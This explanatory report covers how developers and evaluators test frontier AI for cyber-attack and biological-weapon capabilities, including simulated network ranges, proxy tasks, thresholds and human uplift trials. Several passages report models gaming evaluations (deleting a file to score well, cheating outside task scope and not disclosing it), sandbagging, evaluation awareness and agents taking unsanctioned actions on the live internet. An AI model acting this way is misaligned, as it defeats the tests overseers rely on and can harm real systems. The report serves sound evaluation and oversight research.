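The tests were 50 unpublished capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver finds a hidden piece of text by breaking into a practice system. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them, or 22 percent. Its success rate was 40 percent on puzzles about avoiding detection and attribution, 30 percent on developing malware, 11 percent on gathering information and 6 percent on exploiting flaws. These scores date from early 2025 and are no guide to current models, but they show that an overall success rate can hide large differences between types of task.

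A model can lower the cost of a step without raising the chance of success. For example, a competent criminal may always complete a certain step, but only after months of work. A model that shortens the work lets him attack more often, which is a scale-dependent risk, while a model that gets someone through a step he could never complete creates a type-dependent risk. Rodriguez and colleagues call these effects "throughput uplift" and "capability uplift", and they judged that the AI of the time mainly added speed and scale. But the cost score they propose draws on time saved, success rates, the expertise required and the ability to repeat a task across many targets, so a high score would not by itself show which kind of risk had grown.

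### Benchmarks, bottleneck tests and simulations

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published in April 2025, sorts developers' practice into three classes: relative capability assessments (which rely mostly on benchmarks), bottleneck assessments, and threat simulations. These run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, though the Forum acknowledges that the line between bottleneck assessments and threat simulations is often blurred.

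In a relative capability assessment, developers use benchmarks, which are standard tests, to compare a new model with one they have already judged. If the new model scores consistently lower in biology than a model they considered safe to release without special protection, they can infer that it is safe too. They can also show that it is about as capable as an older model whose safeguards they will copy. This method is quick and sufficient for many models behind the frontier, but any mistake in judging the older model carries over to the new one. It also becomes unreliable close to a threshold, where a small gain in score may mean a large gain in danger. It can miss new kinds of ability altogether. For example, a model that gains a new way to assist with laboratory work may need close study even if its general scores are unremarkable.

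Bottleneck assessments test the limiting step, using benchmarks, probing by experts or controlled trials. If a model cannot get anyone past a step that every route must include, developers can conclude that the risk would stay low even if they shared the model widely, however well it does on other steps. This conclusion depends on experts having identified the right step. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of devising new biological threats, an agreed bottleneck. A model that fails at this may still help in ways that nobody tested. Testers also usually examine one model at a time, but an attacker could take ideas from one and practical details from another. If a model gets past every bottleneck the experts can identify, developers may add safeguards as a precaution or move on to a more realistic test.

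In a threat simulation, people or models carry out a substantial part of the scenario, with safe substitutes for the dangerous parts. For example, some novices might attempt a core sequence of laboratory steps with the model, while others use only ordinary online resources. Evaluators don't have to guess in advance which step will be the bottleneck. Because the same people do the steps in order, the result also captures some of the retries and dependence between steps that multiplying separate scores leaves out.

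Simulations can overstate the risk, because the organisers give participants a goal, a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find for himself. A trial with few participants may also miss a real effect and so understate the risk. Because simulations are expensive, the Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge the risk from AI in general, instead of repeating them for every model.

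### Proxy tasks

Most of these tests rely on a proxy task, a safer task that needs the same skills as the dangerous one. Producing a real weapon or attacking a real power station would break the law and endanger the testers. Even a threat simulation replaces the most dangerous parts. The evaluator therefore has to assume that performance on the proxy predicts performance on the real task, which nobody can check directly.

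Evaluators can check a proxy task indirectly by giving it to people of known ability. If trained virologists score no better than first-year students, the task does not measure expertise in virology. Evaluators can also compare the proxy with a simulation, to see whether performance on the proxy correlates with success in the more realistic setting. The Frontier Model Forum describes using simulation data in this way to calibrate bottleneck tests. Where such evidence is scarce, developers rely on expert judgement and add a safety margin.

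*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives that judgement a structure. The study sets out a six-step cyber attack and estimates the chance of success at one step, developing and deploying malware. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), security experts look at increasingly difficult tasks that a model can solve, then estimate how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete the step. The researchers chose the malware step because it is closely related to coding, for which several benchmarks exist. This makes sense for trying out a method, but an evaluator who always chose steps this way might never test the bottleneck.

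Gekker and colleagues collect cases in which a proxy measured the wrong thing. One model, asked to extract hidden text from a file, gave the right answer without opening the file, evidently because its training data had included the puzzle. Another system earned points for making its output match the contents of a file, so it deleted the file, returned nothing and received a nearly perfect score. A security contest that several teams have used to test models includes a maze-solving puzzle with little connection to security. On multiple-choice tests with four options, a model can score 25 percent on average by guessing. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to consider how a model reached its answer, and to include overlapping tests so that one lucky success has little effect on the result.

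A proxy can also fail when its questions are sound but don't test the step that holds people back. Suppose experts believe that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skill. A model may correctly answer nearly all of a set of written questions about laboratory methods, but a novice with a perfect written method may still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that a culture looks wrong. An evaluator who mistook the written score for success at the physical step would greatly overestimate the danger.

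Exam results can also understate how much a model could help someone. A model with mediocre results might still be good at looking at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggesting what went wrong. OpenAI has used virology troubleshooting questions that combine text and images, with medical professionals as the comparison. These questions are closer to laboratory practice, but they test only the advice, not whether a person can carry it out, so researchers have also studied novices working in a real laboratory.

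### Setting the passing level

Gekker and colleagues say a capability threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure, correspond strongly to the threat model, and be easy to resolve, so that experts who see the results agree on whether the model has crossed it. They accept that people will argue about where to set the threshold, but they want that argument to happen while the test is still being designed. Once the results are in, a dispute about the threshold is also a dispute about whether to release a particular model.

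In the infrastructure example, testers can easily measure whether the code works 10 percent of the time. Gekker and colleagues suggest tying this figure to the threat model by running the code against the security products that the operators use, since code that ordinary products stop would do little harm. An insider with a 10 percent chance per try has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once if he can make seven independent tries without anyone noticing, but only a 10 percent chance if the first failure gets him caught. A threshold that specifies a success rate should therefore also specify the number of attempts.

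Developers also commonly compare novices using the model with human experts. If the novices perform well below the level of a virologist with a doctorate, for example, developers may treat this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. The comparison is easy to explain, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that it assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only as ability approaches expert level. A much weaker performance might be enough for a step that depends more on patience than on exceptional ability.

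### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Capability thresholds are the most common type in developers' frameworks, even though a capability is only an indirect proxy for risk, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* acknowledges. Limiting the harm itself would be more direct. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have long used such thresholds. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable.

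In principle, the case for such limits is strong. Society cares about deaths and losses, and a company that looks only at capabilities may restrict a harmless one. A common unit also lets companies compare biology with cyber attacks, where separate capability thresholds might allow far more danger in one field than in the other. If a company fixes the limit in advance, it will find it harder to decide, once a model is finished, that the estimated risk is acceptable after all. Regulators can also leave companies free to find the best safeguards instead of writing premature ones into law. Koessler and colleagues add that companies have mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm is, which can make thresholds too strict.

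The main argument for capability thresholds is that evaluators can measure capabilities far more reliably than they can estimate risk. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers. Errors also compound along the chain of steps. If experts can only say that each of eight steps has a 40 to 60 percent chance of success, the chance of completing the attack is anywhere from 0.07 to 1.7 percent, and they must still estimate the number of attackers and victims. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also warns that estimates for rare catastrophes may yield a very broad range instead of a clear line, and it recommends adequate margins of safety.

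Koessler and colleagues raise three further objections. First, people use general-purpose models in so many ways that nobody can foresee all the consequences, and a developer may not be responsible for every one. Second, a company that wants to release its model has a motive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that easier. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, which would make it harder for any one assessor to skew the overall estimate. Third, somebody has to decide how much risk to life is acceptable in return for the benefits of AI. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make this choice implicitly whenever they release a model, so the difficulty is a reason to start discussing it early.

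Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Raman and colleagues overstate this position when they describe it as favouring thresholds defined primarily in terms of risk. Current practice already leaves some room for judgements about risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, once a model has crossed a capability threshold, developers consider its safeguards and society's resilience before deciding whether they can release it.

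For example, suppose a company decides that the chance of completing the eight-step attack must stay below 5 percent, and experts estimate that the seven easier steps together have a 70 percent chance of success. The hard step's success rate must then stay below about 7 percent, which becomes the passing level for its test. Testers only have to measure that one rate, and anyone who disputes the level can see which assumptions produced it. If experts later find that the easier steps are harder than they thought, the company can recalculate the level before the next test.

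## Testing whether the model can do the task

Once evaluators have chosen a task and set its passing level, they can give the task to the model alone and see whether it finishes. This test suits cyber attacks, because a model with the right software can carry out every step itself. It is less informative about biological weapons, because a person still has to handle the materials.

### Setting up the runs

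In a cyber test, the environment usually consists of virtual machines, simulated computers that the evaluator can reset after every attempt. A model only produces text, so a program called a scaffold passes its commands to the machines and returns their output. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the scaffold used for the 32-step simulated attack mentioned earlier, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built. The model reasons about the situation, issues a command, reads the result and repeats. It can use Kali Linux, an operating system with security-testing software, and some extra tools. When the record of the run grows too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold condenses it, so a run can continue for up to 100 million tokens.

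A run also needs an outcome that the evaluator can check, such as whether the model has obtained a hidden piece of text. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), adds that a task should have clear capability requirements, a well-defined difficulty, a controlled environment and reproducible conditions. Irregular recommends running each task several times because models perform inconsistently. It then plots the success rate against task difficulty and finds the difficulty at which the rate falls below a preset figure, such as 10 percent. This gives decision-makers a single number but discards information, since a model that solves 9 percent of the tasks beyond that point gets the same rating as one that solves none.

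Evaluators do elicitation before the final test runs, trying out prompts, tools and scaffolds on practice tasks. They keep these tasks separate from the final ones so that they don't tune the setup to the test. They also need a version of the model without its safeguards, since a refusal would otherwise look like inability. There is always something else to try, so they need a stopping rule. A sensible one is to stop when another competent team could not quickly raise the score.

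The token budget alone can change the result. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task on its narrower cyber tasks, to compare models over time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within that cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. The cap is reasonable for studying trends, but the capped score understated the model's ability on the sixth task.

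Attackers may also try harder than evaluators do. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind tries to misuse its own models, with safe substitutes for the real harm. They say that if the testers fail, it is naive to conclude that outsiders would fail too, unless the evaluator also considers factors such as how much more effort a bad actor might make.

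### Why failures are weaker evidence than successes

One verified success shows that a model can do the task, at least under the conditions of the test. Showing that it can't is much harder, because a model that can do the task may still fail several times by chance. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent has a 59 percent chance of failing five runs in a row.

Suppose the model succeeds on each run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The probability of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with n failures, the evaluator looks for the value of p at which such a streak would occur only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

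95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all failures | True success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 20 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

A model that fails a task 20 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 14 percent. At that rate, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In the previous section's eight-step example, the passing level for the hardest step was about 7 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model is below that level, an evaluator needs 42 runs without a success, or 66 runs if the evaluator planned in advance to allow one success.

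Establishing a low upper limit on a model's success rate is slow and expensive. On AISI's newest simulated network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that rate, 299 runs would cost about $50,000 and take more than six months if run one after another. Even if every run failed, the evaluator would have ruled out only success rates above 1 percent, on one task.

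The formula also accounts only for chance. All the runs share the same prompt, tools and scaffold, so if a bug in the scaffold blocks a necessary command, an evaluator learns nothing about the model from a thousand failures. To rule out a capability, the evaluator therefore needs enough runs, good elicitation, and a reason to think that other versions of the task would give the same result. All three are needed for the "inability" safety case that Shah and colleagues describe, which is an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause harm.

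A single success leaves it unclear how often the model would succeed again. One success in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate as low as 0.3 percent. A rate that low might be reassuring for a laboratory procedure that takes weeks, but it might not be for an attack that software can repeat cheaply.

### AISI's simulated network attack

AISI used to adapt public capture-the-flag puzzles, but later built its own simulated networks, called cyber ranges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the puzzles were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. They also test skills one at a time. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Single-task tests therefore seem to overestimate the risk in practice,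 since they conceal these failures and make a model look more capable of a whole attack than it is, but Irregular concludes that they underestimate it.

The 32-step attack takes place on a range called The Last Ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the range has four subnets, or sections of the network, with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model must study the network, exploit flaws, obtain credentials and move from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

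AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level puzzles, so it was much more reliable on single problems than on the full sequence.

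AISI then tested a later checkpoint of the same model and reported the results in May. In December it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
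| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three completions to six could be due to chance. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45 percent, they would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range based on industrial control systems that no model had completed before, which makes a real improvement more likely. The Decoder reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

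AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. The range left out much of what makes real attacks difficult. It had no active defenders, few defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The three completions in ten runs therefore don't estimate how often the model would succeed against a defended company.

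### Zero Energy

AISI made Zero Energy harder than The Last Ones. The range represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research and has stronger security controls, including automated protection software on its machines. It also lacks the deliberately planted route of weaknesses that an attacker could follow in The Last Ones. The model has to gain administrative control of the section that holds the research.

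AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has placed at its Critical cyber level, solved the range in all eleven completed runs. A twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all twelve of its runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's result puts its true success rate above 78 percent with 95 percent confidence, by the same reasoning that gives the limits for failures.

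A setup error gave both models an easier start than AISI intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that the models had too much access to internal systems from the beginning, though no login credentials. They could skip the outer machines that were meant to block them. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over such a network from inside, but not that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

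Zero Energy still had no human defenders, real users or cloud services, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features because it worked badly in the simulation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and said it is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so the missing defenders don't make the result harmless.

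*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), argues that assessments now probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. These tests are much more complex and expensive, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. A model that fails against an excellent team might still succeed against an ordinary one, so an evaluator who wants to rule out a capability would need defenders typical of the real targets.

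### Milestones and early warning

The attack on The Last Ones has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, so evaluators can score how far a model got even when it didn't finish. On a pass-or-fail test, a model that completes one step and a model that completes 31 both score zero, so the first warning may come from a model that can already carry out the whole attack.

Google DeepMind's way of planning safeguards works better with milestones than with a single pass or fail. Shah and colleagues describe linking each capability threshold to a measurable score, forecasting when models will reach it, and preparing protections in time. An evaluator cannot make such a forecast if the only result so far is that every model failed. If one generation of models reaches the third milestone and the next reaches the sixth, the developer knows it may have little time left to prepare. The approach also assumes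 that general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Milestone scores let an evaluator check this assumption for a particular attack.

On The Last Ones, partial scores gave this kind of warning. Opus 4.6 already completed half the steps on average before AISI reported any complete run. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol completed none of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all of them, so a developer who tracked only complete runs would have had no time to prepare. The people who built the range had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

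Tasks of graded difficulty can serve the same purpose. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in one of the company's test suites, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. The suite therefore showed a large improvement and can still measure further gains.

The number of steps a model completes can be misleading because steps differ in difficulty. A model that completes 22 of 32 steps is not necessarily two-thirds of the way to a successful attack, since the remaining ten may include the bottleneck. A model can also get stuck before it reaches the skill being tested. In April, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, as AISI acknowledged. To address this,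 evaluators can start some runs at a later step and supply the results of the earlier ones. This also gives the success rate at each step for an actor who has reached it, which is needed for the threat model.

If a cyber range has no planted attack route, evaluators cannot list the steps in advance. They can still treat gaining control of particular machines or accounts as milestones, but a model that finds an unexpected route may bypass several of them. It could then complete the attack and still receive a low partial score.

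### When the result is wrong

A false failure can make a dangerous model look safe, and a false success can lead evaluators to credit a model with a capability it lacks. The final score may look normal in both cases, so evaluators have to read the transcripts, the records of what the model did in each run. A run may have failed because the model lacked the skill, or because a tool crashed or the token budget ran out. If the score rises when testers fix the tool or increase the budget, the original test did not elicit the model's full ability.

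A broken task can make the score too low or too high. A machine that fails to start can make a task impossible, and evaluators can suspect this when every model stops at the same point. Having a human expert solve the task first helps catch such faults. Zero Energy's setup error instead made the task easier. If a task or its solution appeared in the training data, the model may repeat the answer without doing the work. Gekker and colleagues describe such a case, in which the model never opened the file it was supposed to examine. Evaluators can detect this contamination by writing a new version of the task with a different answer. A model that has only memorised the solution will do much worse on the new version.

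Cheating is another source of false successes. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had monitored for cheating in cyber evaluations had attempted it. AISI defines cheating as acting outside the scope of the task, which does not imply an intention to deceive. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. If a model tries to cheat in 7.8 percent of runs, and the runs are independent, ten runs have a 56 percent chance of including at least one attempt. Since one success can be enough to show that a model has a capability, evaluators have to verify each success separately.

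Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to detect cheating. AISI found that when testers asked, models' answers did not consistently disclose cheating, and their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before acting, often did not mention it. Evaluators therefore have to compare the actions in the transcript with the rules of the task. This is easier on a range with a planned route, because a shortcut visibly departs from that route. On a range like Zero Energy, the task is to find an unplanned route, so evaluators have to state in advance which machines and methods are not allowed.

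Evaluations in 2026 also reached real systems. AISI's own tests included 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. Evaluators therefore have to contain a test on the assumption that a model may attack anything it can reach.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In April 2026, AISI described placing OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent worked out whose platform it was on, who one of the operators was, and when AISI had done some of its research. Evaluators may therefore be wrong to assume that a model will mistake a test for real use.

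A model that knows it is being tested can still show real capability, just as a pilot can show real skill in a simulator, but the result is less reliable if that knowledge changes how the model performs. Evaluators can check for this by running the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, such as artificial file names, and comparing the success rates. They can also search the model's chain of thought for remarks about testing. But models often leave their cheating out of that reasoning, so finding no such remarks is weak evidence that a model is unaware of the test.

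Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the most serious threat to ruling out a capability, because more runs do not help. A model that withholds its ability on every run breaks the assumption behind the upper limit, so 300 failures would be as misleading as three. Evaluators can still look for signs of sandbagging. The model might fail easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind, or improve sharply after a little extra training that is unlikely to have taught it the skill. On 100 multiple-choice questions where guessing would get about 25 right, a score of 10 would suggest that the model knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, or that the answer key is wrong.

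These signs can miss a model that underperforms more subtly, for example by failing at a plausible rate that rises with difficulty. In December 2025, AISI published an evaluation of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. It took the form of an auditing game, in which one team prepares models, some of which underperform on purpose, and another team tries to identify those that do. Unlike an evaluator testing a new model, the organisers know which models are sandbagging, so they can measure how often each method is right.

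## Testing whether the model helps people do the task

In biology, a person still has to do the laboratory work, and a model's score does not show how far that person would get with the model's help. Evaluators measure this with a human uplift trial. They recruit people who resemble the actor in the threat model, randomly assign some to use the model and the rest to use only existing tools, and give everyone the same task. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift.

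Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may differ from those who don't. If the most motivated students were the first to try it, they might do better with or without its help. Random assignment balances motivation, skill and patience across both groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow.

### Designing a trial

A trial's participants determine which threat model it can inform. Trials with novices suit thresholds about people with basic technical training, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could help specialists design a new weapon. In a post published by METR (2026), a co-author of the largest laboratory trial so far expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit, success in novel research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

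The control group should have whatever the actor would have without the model. Organisers now have to block AI deliberately, because search engines display AI-written answers above their results. If they block too little, the control group gets some of the model's help and the uplift looks smaller than it is. If they also block ordinary tools, the uplift looks larger than it is.

A trial's length affects what kind of uplift it detects. Suppose a model only saves time, so that its users finish in three weeks and the control group in six. In a four-week trial, only the model's users would finish, which would look like a type-dependent risk even though the control group could also do the task with more time. An eight-week trial would show only a difference in speed.

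Organisers also choose an endpoint, the result that decides the trial, and should register it publicly before they see any data. Finally, they decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. As in tests of the model alone, a trial that informs a capability threshold needs them off, because otherwise it would measure the model and its safeguards together.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and were given eight weeks in a working laboratory. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The trial then randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind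 and OpenAI as well as the internet, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

Five tasks represented the work of recreating a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could retry as often as they liked within the 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

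The primary endpoint was completing the three middle tasks, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence. Four people in the model group (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the model group about 76 percent of the time. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

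Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that access to the AI models raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86 percent that the effect is positive. This is weaker evidence than the planned comparison because they chose the analysis after seeing the low completion rates, but it uses much more of the data.

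The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the model group did so about six days sooner. Even there, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable.

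Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models had helped them, while people without models became more convinced that one would have. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, but usage wasn't randomly assigned, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

The result applies to models from mid-2025. Participants got GPT-5 only on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, and the developers have since released much stronger models. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, and people who reached the virus task received ready-made DNA for it instead of having to use their own, so the 5 percent figure doesn't measure a novice's chance of making a virus from nothing. But 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image, so practised users might have got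 more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants needed depends on how often people succeed. If a fraction p of the control group completes the task and a fraction q of the model group does, a standard approximation is:

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

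The constant 7.85 comes from two conventions: a two-sided test at the 5 percent significance level, and 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of the specified size. If 5 percent of people complete the task without the model and 10 percent complete it with the model, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group. Every row of the table assumes that the model doubles the completion rate.

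| Completion without and with the model | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 80 | 130 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 715 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 3,800 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 39,000 |

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent, for which about 75 people per group are enough. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. The actual rates were far lower, and the researchers calculate that their trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is about the strongest conclusion one can draw from these results. A repeat of the same size would be more informative if newer models helped a great deal, since it would have roughly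 an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points, the METR post's example of larger uplift.

For the outcomes that worry evaluators most, the baseline may be below 5 percent. If one novice in a thousand could complete a whole pathway unaided, a trial would need 47,000 people to detect a doubling of that rate, far more than any laboratory could train or supervise. Evaluators therefore measure intermediate endpoints, such as how many participants reach a certain step. More people reach these endpoints, so a smaller trial can detect a difference between the groups.

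In the Active Site trial, the results on these endpoints were more worrying than the main result. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task. However, the steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who fails an early step also misses the later ones.

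The exception was the final step of assembling DNA, where the internet group did better. Someone who looked only at progress would conclude that models helped with this task, but the finished products don't support that conclusion. As with milestones in a cyber attack, progress is a poor guide to success if a late step stops nearly everyone who reaches it.

Intermediate endpoints also give researchers more results to choose from, and with enough of them one will probably favour the model by chance. Registering the endpoints in advance limits that choice. When plans have to change, the timing matters. Hong and colleagues lowered the passing level for producing the virus after the trial had ended, but before they learned who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new level to favour either one.

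### Writing a protocol and carrying it out

A few months before Active Site's results came out, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported much larger uplift. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means an essential component is missing. It checked selected protocols in a laboratory.

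Multiplying the odds of success by 4.7 raises the probability of success by a smaller factor. If 30 percent of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol (an invented figure), their odds would be 3 to 7. Multiplying these odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of 67 percent, a little over twice as high. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the result as "almost five times more likely", which would be nearly right only if very few people in the internet group had succeeded.

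Both findings can be true because people who have a protocol still need to carry it out. Suppose that 15 percent of people with a feasible protocol finish the laboratory work, whichever group they are in. The model would then have a large effect on writing, and completion would more than double, from 4.5 percent to 10 percent, but a trial with 153 participants would usually not detect this increase. The laboratory effect could also be smaller if people understand a protocol less well when a model has written it for them. CSIS makes the same distinction between writing and production.

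Other computer-based tests agree with AISI's. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology tasks, and found that models made them 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets had expert scores, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them. Scale Labs, which ran the study with academic partners and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, adds that the models' refusals did not appear to matter much.

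The models often did better alone than with a novice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions. Experts averaged 22 percent and novices with models 28 percent, while recent models answering alone scored 55 to 61 percent. Some novices evidently failed to get the best answers out of the models or did not trust them, even though they could have closed most of the gap on a written test by copying the models' answers.

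Transformer reports that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in AISI's internal studies, which seems to conflict with Active Site's result. But AISI said only that it hoped to publish more of this research, and nobody can tell whether the two results conflict without group sizes and completion rates.

### Trials by developers

Two early trials found no significant uplift. In 2024, RAND compared 15 teams planning a biological attack, and OpenAI gave 100 people research tasks related to creating a biological threat. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the ratio of performance with a model to performance without it as 0.94 for RAND and 1.15 for OpenAI. Both trials used models that are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

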